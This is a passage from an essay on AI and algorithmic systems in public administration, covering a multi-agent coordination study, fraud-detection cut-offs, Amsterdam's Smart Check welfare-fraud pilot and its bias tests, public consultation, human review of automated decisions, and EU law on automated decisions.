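Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that coordination has some value and ask who should be in charge. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a similar question with AI agents in *Worse Together*. They compared a single agent serving several users with a team in which each user had a separate agent, when the users had competing requests for one limited resource.

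The single coordinating agent did better in all four settings. When researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, a coordinator using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't. In large teams, many agents never acted. When groups shared a food order or a booking, the coordinator honored one user's special request about twice as often as the team did.

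These results support central coordination, but they have little bearing on Hayek's problem, because the coordinator received every user's request directly and didn't have to extract knowledge from a reluctant or distant manager. The clinic setting comes closer. Urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and fitting one in meant moving someone else's routine appointment. In half of the scenarios, the facts about a patient's urgency were scattered over several calls. The coordinator succeeded in 85% of these cases and the team in 70%.

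Missing information explains only part of the difference. In 57% of the cases where the Opus 5 team failed to book a patient in time, the agent handling the patient already had every relevant fact. Often it had booked a later day instead of displacing someone. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on facts they heard from other callers, and to make the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator without these instructions. Telling the agents more clearly what the clinic wanted helped more than putting one agent in charge. A coordinator with the same instructions might have improved too, so this doesn't show that separate agents are better.

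### The objective, the action and the cut-off

AI can remove the need for standard input. A claimant can write a letter instead of ticking boxes, and a farmer can send a photograph. This matters because many of the facts that older schemes ignored had no place on a form. But the clinic's instructions were about what to do, and more reading would not have supplied them.

The clinic's measure of success was also a simplification. It counted whether the clinic had rebooked the displaced patient, but not how long that patient had to wait. Farrell and Shalizi give an older example from the Work Projects Administration, an American jobs program of the 1930s, which had to choose between helping the unemployed immediately and stimulating the wider economy. They quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht's remark that "you can't optimize a trade-off". An AI system could predict how many people each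 plan would help, and when, but however accurate its predictions were, somebody would still have to decide how much a job this winter was worth compared with two jobs next year.

Actions are usually less detailed than the information behind them. An office that can only pay or refuse must reduce every letter to one of those two decisions, however carefully it reads. Under China's rule of one land category per parcel, even a perfect image model would have to give each parcel a single category. AI could make a wider range of actions practical, for example by calculating a different payment for each family, but only if the law allowed it.

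Cut-offs remain for a similar reason. If 15,000 families apply for 10,000 grants, the last family to receive one may differ from the first family refused by only a phrase in a letter. A better model changes which families are near the line and can put more of the neediest above it. Shrinking payments gradually down the ranking would soften the effect, but the money would still run out at some point on the list.

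Some standardization is also worth keeping because it protects people. Tenants benefited when every lord had to use bushels of the same size. Two neighbors in the same benefit category can compare what they received and complain if the amounts differ. If an AI system judged each neighbor's letter individually, either might get a fairer decision, but they would find it much harder to tell whether they had.

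## Designing AI systems for administration

Cut-offs matter even when an agency has no fixed number of grants to award. If it uses a model to look for fraud, someone has to choose the score above which officials investigate a claim, and that choice can determine whether the model does more good than harm.

### When most flags are wrong

When fraud is rare, most of the claims flagged by a seemingly accurate model can be honest. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, 100 of them fraudulent, and its model flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. That makes 90 correct flags and 495 wrong ones, so 85% of the flags are wrong. If an official needs three hours to review each of the 585 flags, the reviews take 1,755 hours, about a year of one person's work.

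To decide whether this is worthwhile, the agency has to value what a flag achieves and what it costs. Let $V$ be the saving from stopping a fraudulent claim, $c$ the cost of a review, and $h$ the harm to an honest claimant whose payment is late because of the review. If a claim has a probability $p$ of being fraudulent, reviewing it is worthwhile when $pV$ exceeds $c + (1-p)h$, or

$$p > \frac{c + h}{V + h}$$

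If $V$ is €2,000, $c$ is €120 and $h$ is €150, then $p$ must be above about 13%. In the example, 15% of flags are right, so the model meets this threshold on average, but claims just above the cut-off are less likely to be fraudulent than those with the highest scores. Suppose a stricter cut-off would catch 70% of the fraud and wrongly flag only 1% of honest claims.

| | Loose cut-off | Strict cut-off |
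|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Honest claims flagged | 495 | 99 |
| Hours of review | 1,755 | 507 |
| Net benefit if $h$ is €150 | €35,550 | €104,870 |
| Net benefit if $h$ is €1,000 | −€385,200 | €20,720 |

With the lower figure for harm, both cut-offs are better than no model, but the strict one is worth about three times as much as the loose one. Loosening the cut-off adds 416 reviews, and less than 5% of them (20) find fraud. If late payments make people miss their rent and cost them €1,000 each, the loose cut-off does far more harm than good. An agency that counted only its own costs would not notice, because on that basis the two cut-offs look almost equally good (€109,800 and €119,720).

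The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common fraud is. If half the claims in a sample were fraudulent, only 5% of the same model's flags would be wrong. Records of past investigations tend to contain a similarly high share of fraud, because they cover people somebody already suspected.

In October 2026 Britain's welfare department said that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Because the statement covers only direct referrals, the department may still use models to select claims for other checks. It put benefit fraud at 2.2% but did not say what the percentage was of. If 2.2% of claims were fraudulent, 71% of the flags from the model in the example would still be wrong.

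### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to get its welfare fraud model right. Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

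In Amsterdam a caseworker screens each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would eventually take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases, and save €2.4 million a year.

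The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual inputs, and the final version used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. *Researchworthiness*, the model's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, lists assessments of its effects on privacy and human rights, and training to stop staff from trusting the score too much. One employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the decision.

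The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city, called for the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site, the council objected that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without democratic control, and that processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate. The council noted that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, 64% of the flags from the model in the earlier example would be wrong.

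The city removed age and some other variables in response, but carried on.

### The bias tests

In May 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Staff then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives results for the original model that show why it is hard to say whether such a model is fair:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
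|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalize the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would burden the groups equally. This share equals the share of applicants flagged multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong (for non-Dutch applicants, 53.0% × 33.3% = 17.7%). So if the model flags one group less often, the shares wrongly flagged can be equal only if its flags on that group are wrong more often.

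By the city's chosen measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for the same biases, which few agencies do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite biases, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

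The data scientists then reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case influenced the model's predictions. A case with double weight counts as much as two ordinary cases. Among applicants who had made significant errors, they gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones. They did the reverse among applicants whose files needed no investigation. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

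Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the correction might not hold for smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, and that biases affecting them would be hard to detect.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations, but the applications it flagged were about as likely to deserve one as those flagged manually. The bias had also reversed, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

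Part of the poor performance is easier to explain than the reversed bias. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits, so the city's cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags.

openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favorable account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. On performance, Lighthouse Reports is more convincing because it had the city's detailed results and published them. On bias, "inconclusive" may be right. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. That is a gap of about 22%, but chance alone would produce one at least as large about 15% of the time.

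The accounts also conflict on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each one alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced manual screening, which left nothing to compare the model with.

The project team wanted to test for about another year, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

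De Zwart sees this as the failure of careful design. The city had followed nearly all the standard advice on responsible AI and still ended up with a model it could not defend. Weerts (2026) partly supports this view in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, arguing that metrics and technical fixes are never enough to detect and prevent discrimination, because the risk also depends on what happens to people after selection and whether they can get mistakes corrected in time.

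But the pilot also served its purpose. The city tested the model on a limited number of people, measured the results and stopped, whereas Robodebt ran for years and pursued hundreds of thousands of people. The evidence fits this more favorable view better, with three reservations. People flagged in the pilot faced real investigations. The council had made its argument about proportionality 20 months before the city stopped. Amsterdam also went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased, without correcting the bias.

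A model used to find people to help needs a less demanding test, because a wrong flag does little harm. Since July 2025 Amsterdam has used one to identify applications that qualify for municipal tax relief, with an official making the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. The main danger there is that the model will miss someone who qualifies.

### Measurements and comparison cases

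Lighthouse Reports also found that Smart Check wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and that reweighting for nationality had widened this gap, which the city had not checked for. Scientific foresters similarly left firewood and grazing out of their accounts. An agency can guard against such omissions by listing, before launch, the harms a system could cause without lowering its own score. For a fraud model, these might include days of delay, missed rent, and eligible people who give up their applications.

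Testing a model for bias against different groups requires collecting sensitive data. Amsterdam kept nationality out of its model but needed it for the bias tests. Testing many groups also produces false alarms, since an agency that compares 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one apparent bias even if the model has none.

The measurements also need a comparison, such as the one the Polish clinics had on days when the AI was off. A welfare office could send a random tenth of its applications to caseworkers who don't see the score, which would also keep those caseworkers in practice. The drawback is that some applicants get the worse method until the agency learns which one it is. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), itself an audit of a public employment service, finds comparatively few independent evaluations of deployed systems, so most agencies can't rely on someone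 else's results.

Finding out what a model misses can be especially time-consuming. In the fraud example, ten frauds remain among the 9,415 unflagged claims. Reviewing a random 300 of those claims would take 900 hours and find, on average, 0.3 frauds.

### Advice, overrides and a way back

A new system can start by giving advice that officials are free to ignore, as Indian farmers could ignore a monsoon forecast, or by running without consequences, as Smart Check did in its first test. The agency then pays for two processes and waits longer for any savings. Advice can also have much the same effect as an order if officials think following it will protect them from blame.

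*Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) suggests a remedy, which it presents as an untested idea. A judge would have to make a prediction before seeing the computer's, and if the two predictions differed by enough, the judge and the computer would both have to list reasons.

Allowing overrides helps when an official knows a fact that the record omits. But the American bail judges' overrides made results worse on average, so an agency should record the reason for each override and check later which reasons and which officials tend to be right. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes ten minutes of writing, however, a tired official will agree more often. Asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements would reduce this bias but add paperwork.

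Starting small limits the damage from a bad system, though a small pilot may not settle whether the system is biased, as Amsterdam found. A system is also easier to stop if the old process still exists. Amsterdam could go back because it still had caseworkers who knew how to screen applications. An agency that had dismissed its caseworkers to pay for a model would have nothing to replace the model with. Some harm remains even after a system is gone, and *AI Debris* (2026) uses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as its well-documented example.

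### Who has to find the evidence

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, recently stopped child benefit for families because data wrongly suggested they had emigrated. According to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not 'adequately consider' impact* (2026), the National Audit Office found that 23,000 families wrongly lost the benefit and that HMRC, which was short of experienced staff, had removed a check against payroll tax records. Someone who pays tax on a British salary every month has probably not emigrated, so the government could have used its own records to clear many of these families.

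If the burden of proof stays with the agency, it has to look for such evidence itself and keep paying claimants until it finds some. Suppose each of the 585 flagged claimants in the fraud example is due €1,000 during the review. If the agency keeps paying, the 495 honest claimants receive €495,000 on time, and the 90 fraudulent ones receive €90,000, some of which the agency may never recover.

Amsterdam has moved some of this work from recipients to the city. People on welfare who had earnings used to return a paper income declaration with a payslip, a process that Algorithm Register describes as error-prone and stressful. The city now retrieves the income data itself. This makes recipients more legible to the city. A mistake in the central data can affect someone who never filled in a form, so people still need a way to correct it.

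Someone without payslips could send bank statements or a letter from a former colleague, and a language model could help read them. But a letter is easier to forge than a tax record, and two officials may judge the same letter differently, so accepting evidence in any form will let some fraud through and make decisions less consistent.

### Where discretion goes

Automating a rule gives discretion to different people. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in Dutch student grants. Officials once knew many of the students and set each grant individually. They might give a woman less because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for college. By the early 1980s, officials could do little except accept or reject the computer's decision. After a new law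 in 1986, most of them just typed forms into the computer.

This ended one kind of arbitrary decision, but designers still had to decide what the law's vague terms meant before they could program it. An administrative court later rejected their interpretation of the rules on travel expenses. Useful exceptions can also disappear. Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a traffic fine if a driver proved that a sign had been missing, but the automated system and the law behind it did not allow this.

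Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) find in *Automated Discretion* that software engineers' discretion seems to have grown, and that data analysts now have a lot of it too. Computers decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that Dutch people file each year. Other agencies use the resulting income figures for means-tested benefits, so a tax programmer's choice can affect someone's rent support.

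The people who enter the data also gain power. Pääkkönen and colleagues discuss a Los Angeles system that ranked homeless people for housing based on their answers to a survey. Staff at different agencies recorded the same applicant's answers differently, partly because of the applicant's attitude, and this influenced who got a home.

In Amsterdam, individual caseworkers probably had less influence over the model's flags than the investigators whose past judgments became training labels, the staff who set the cut-off at 0.56, or those who chose the measure of fairness. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

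A badly chosen cut-off score affects everyone who applies, whereas a biased caseworker affects only the cases they handle. But a cut-off is easier to inspect and correct because it is a single number. An agency could treat it like a regulation and publish who chose it, when and why, although publishing the cut-off may help some people game the score. The agency would also have to keep the explanation up to date. For example, Amsterdam's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last edited in September 2025, still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot but not the pilot's results.

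## Oversight by officials, courts and affected people

A public register entry can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines the entry for Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers. The entry stresses that a caseworker always has the final say, but a member of a civil-society organization told the researchers that it could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. Caseworkers may be short of time, and if they depart from the tool's advice, they may have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to check.

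Public consultation can have the same weakness, since an agency can document that it listened without letting what it heard change anything.

### Consultation in Allegheny, Detroit and Oakland

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, apply Scott's argument to consultation. They use the term "legibility trap" for consultation records that keep public input that fits official categories and drop the rest. An agency can easily report how many meetings it held, or that residents worried about data security, but objections to building a system at all have no obvious place in a report on how to build it.

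One study examined 22 documents dated from 2014 to 2024. Eight are about a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seven are about police surveillance in Detroit, and seven are about police surveillance in Oakland. For each document, the study recorded who speaks, how the document describes the public's contribution, and which objections made elsewhere are missing.

Since 2016 Allegheny has used its tool to score families when someone calls a hotline to report possible maltreatment. A county document calls community engagement "a priority" and counts six meetings about the project. According to the county's evaluation, the people consulted were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents lists the families whom the tool scores as participants. When people at the meetings asked whether the tool would collect new data,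 presenters replied that it used only data the county already had. Affected families told other researchers that such tools treat poverty as a sign of danger to a child, but no official document records that the county considered this objection.

Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. When the council voted on extending the contract in 2020, the activist Tawana Petty objected that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate defended the extension by saying that crime victims wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a charge of racial injustice as a preference that others could outweigh. A 2021 ordinance then required a hearing and a council vote before the police could deploy new surveillance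 technology, but it let the police bypass the council in emergencies, which the police themselves defined.

Oakland did better because consultation there is a legal condition rather than something the city reports afterwards. The council may approve surveillance technology only after it considers the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finds that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit four features of this arrangement:

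- The law provided for a refusal before anyone proposed a particular system.
- The commission was independent of the police.
- The city had to justify the technology, so residents didn't have to prove it harmful.
- The police had to account for its use every year.

Residents won these powers by organizing against an earlier surveillance center, but the powers are limited. A lawsuit contended that the police and the City Attorney's Office had not handed over documents the commission requested, and the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue them. The council must consider the commission's advice but doesn't have to follow it, and the study includes no example of a purchase that the ordinance stopped.

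### The limits of reading documents

Pandey and Saxena studied documents instead of conducting interviews because they wanted to know what happens to public input once an official writes it down. This is a reasonable way to study records, but it can't establish what the people in charge knew or why they acted.

The objection about poverty in Allegheny comes from a 2019 study co-written by Rhema Vaithianathan, who helped develop the county's tool. At least one developer therefore knew about the objection by then, even if the county's documents leave it out. Pandey and Saxena meant to include a community-written document for each case, but their list has none for Allegheny.

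The account of the Detroit vote comes from a public radio station's report, and the reporter may have left out part of the debate. Petty's objection did reach the council, which voted the other way. That differs from dropping the objection from the record, even if the result is the same.

The study also can't show which of Oakland's four features mattered, because it includes only one partial success. By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed similar laws. A better test would measure how often their councils rejected or changed a proposal, and whether they did so more often where the review body had paid staff.

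Better records of public comments might still help. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* proposes letting readers trace an AI summary of public comments back to the originals, and letting people contest how the summary represents them. An agency would then find it harder to deny that anyone had asked it not to build a system, though it could still build the system.

### Human review of automated decisions

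Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green argues that all of them assume people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that most research contradicts this. In London, for example, police judged three times as many of a face-recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces people's tendency to defer to machines but does not eliminate it.

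Reviewing an algorithm's decisions also gets harder as the algorithm improves. Like any official who can reverse a rule's decisions, a reviewer reduces errors only if more than half of the reversals correct a mistake. If the algorithm is wrong 5% of the time, its error rate in the cases the reviewer reverses must be above 50%, more than ten times its overall rate. Agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, but they then rely on the same staff to find its mistakes.

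The European Commission's research center tested human review of AI advice with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice 55% of the time, whether or not it was biased. Effective reviewers would have rejected the biased system's advice more often. EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that the fair system reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it, so the choice of system made some difference even though human review did not.

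The experiment is good evidence that case-by-case review is a poor way to catch discrimination. One recommendation to hire a man looks reasonable, and the bias may show only across hundreds of decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person who approves each decision from one who reviews a system's overall performance, and the second is much more likely to notice the bias. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether reviewers catch mistakes in individual cases, especially where an official can phone the claimant.

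Evidence from Allegheny County supports review. An independent analysis cited by Pandey and Saxena found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the share of reports the county investigated. Workers reduced it to 9% by considering each case as a whole and allowing for the tool's limitations. Green also acknowledges an evaluation in which staff there overrode many of the tool's errors. A smaller disparity doesn't prove that the decisions were more accurate, but these workers seem to have had useful information of their own, unlike bail judges who have five minutes and a written report.

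Requiring human review can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the leaders who chose such a system and the companies that supplied it were more responsible than the people using it.

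Green proposes requiring an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that its form of human review works, and to get public approval before using it. Amsterdam's city council had a somewhat similar power over Smart Check. The proposal makes the people who choose the system responsible for it, but it also relies on a written justification, and an agency could learn what kind gets approved. An independent body with the staff to check the evidence would make that harder.

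People may still be needed for reasons other than accuracy. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that someone must be able to answer for certain decisions however good the machine is, and that a person's formal presence is not enough. *AllotNet* (2026) proposes a model for allocating humanitarian aid that can queue cases for human review but cannot reject anyone by itself. But a family at the bottom of the queue may still get nothing if the aid runs out.

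### Officials who refuse or delay

Officials can also protect people by not carrying out an order. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) notes that a president's executive orders often have no real effect until they change what public servants do. An unlawful order to stop a group's benefits might need hundreds of clerks to carry it out, and any of them could ask for the legal basis, call a journalist or work slowly. If AI agents handled the payments, a few administrators could stop them in an afternoon by changing the agents' instructions.

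Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that very advanced AI could produce a "despotic Leviathan", a state with too much power over its citizens, and that one way this could happen is by automating officials' discretion. They also warn of the opposite danger, that a state could lose its legitimacy because private groups can do more with AI than it can.

AI could weaken officials' resistance to abuses even if it doesn't replace the officials. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses partly because politicians can't fully observe what they think or do. States now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records that used to be kept in separate systems. An official who would stall an unlawful order at a 5% risk of dismissal might not stall it if the risk were 80%.

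History suggests that resistance by officials is an unreliable protection. Amsterdam's statistics office drew a map of Jewish residents in 1941, and mid-level officials in Tanzania mostly gave in to pressure over the country's planned villages. However, orders that officials quietly shelved are less likely to appear in histories, so the famous cases probably understate how often resistance worked.

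The democratic argument against letting officials stall lawful orders is that voters elect governments to change policy, and an official who stalls is overruling them. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* endorses the complaint that the federal bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire. Secrecy can also hide abuse. The two Australian officials whose deceptions helped keep Robodebt going relied on other people not knowing what they knew, and better monitoring might have exposed them.

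Much depends on who can search officials' messages. An independent investigator who needs grounds for suspicion before searching could catch deception without giving ministers a list of disloyal staff. Officials could also have a protected right to refuse an instruction in writing, giving reasons a court could examine. A written refusal would be easier to defend than quiet delay, which looks the same whether an official is protecting the public or a friend. But the right would do little good under a government that ignores the courts, where quiet delay may be the only option officials have.

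### Caputo and Broughel on scrutiny

Courts and legislators often can't follow what an agency is doing. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which new technology forces government to become more sophisticated and therefore harder for judges and members of Congress to understand. Since 1887, American law has responded by checking whether agencies followed the right procedures instead of whether they made good decisions, and the procedures have piled up.

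Caputo thinks AI could help overseers catch up. A judge can't read a 10,000-page technical record, but a model could search it for a study that contradicts the agency's conclusion. Congress and the public could use models the same way.

Broughel (2026) replies in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that this assumes agencies publish the reasons they acted on. If officials have already decided what to do, AI will mostly help them write a better-looking justification. Broughel thinks better tools won't improve decisions unless agencies become accountable for outcomes.

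Broughel also expects AI to make public comments less useful to agencies. US agencies must invite comments on proposed regulations, and almost all of the 52 program offices in a government survey said that comments had led to some substantive change. If a detailed technical comment costs $5,000 to prepare, few people will submit one unless they have a stake in the regulation and something substantive to say, so officials have reason to take it seriously. If AI cuts the cost to $5, officials can no longer tell who knows the subject. They may then discount every comment, and well-informed people will stop making the effort.

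Regulatory dockets received fake comments before AI made them easier to produce. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet regulation were fake. The old system was not very fair either. Broughel concedes that the biggest regulated companies dominated it. AI might let small businesses that can't afford a lawyer explain their problems to regulators.

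In a note published with the reply, Caputo accepts that legal reforms are probably necessary but suggests that closer scrutiny could give agencies a reason to behave better. Caputo and the reply could both be right, but about different failures. AI should help most when the evidence of a mistake is already in the public record. It can't find unrecorded political motives or unpublished rulings like those against Robodebt. A fair test would give AI to a random half of the reviewers examining agency decisions, then compare how many errors each half finds that agencies have to correct.

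The agencies' own use of AI is already hard to scrutinize. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) reproduces legal scholar Bridget Dooling's argument that US agencies use AI to write some regulations without saying which. Readers often can't detect AI-generated text, so anyone who wanted to challenge improper use of AI wouldn't know which regulation to take to court.

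### What European law lets people do

In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined records from several government bodies to flag people who might be committing fraud. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but held that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights because the system was too hard for outsiders to understand and check.

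Civil-society groups brought the case against SyRI, so no individual had to pay for it or prove that the system had flagged them wrongly. The ruling gives Dutch residents a precedent for challenging a whole system before it harms them. But it came from a lower court, concerned only one system, and did not ban risk models.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that a national law authorizes with suitable safeguards. If a computer stops someone's benefit, they may be able to demand that a person review the case. Green points out that this puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, and that an agency may try to avoid the rule by having an official approve each decision without really examining it.

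Regulators have said that such a rubber stamp does not count as human involvement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A welfare claimant could make a similar argument about a fraud score that officials nearly always follow.

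The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act also requires providers of these systems to enable overseers to be aware of their own tendency to rely too much on AI. Green's evidence on training suggests that awareness alone won't be enough.

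The most useful part of the Act for an affected person is probably the right to an explanation of a decision's main elements and the role a high-risk system played in it. A family could use it to learn that a wrong address had raised its score, and then appeal. But the Act does not let the family refuse assessment by the system, and an explanation won't help much if the rule itself is harsh, as Dutch parents found when they appealed against childcare benefit debts.

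These protections have also been delayed. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used in welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation is probably delayed too, because it applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Until then, people in the EU who lose a benefit because of an AI system must rely mainly on data protection law and ordinary appeals.
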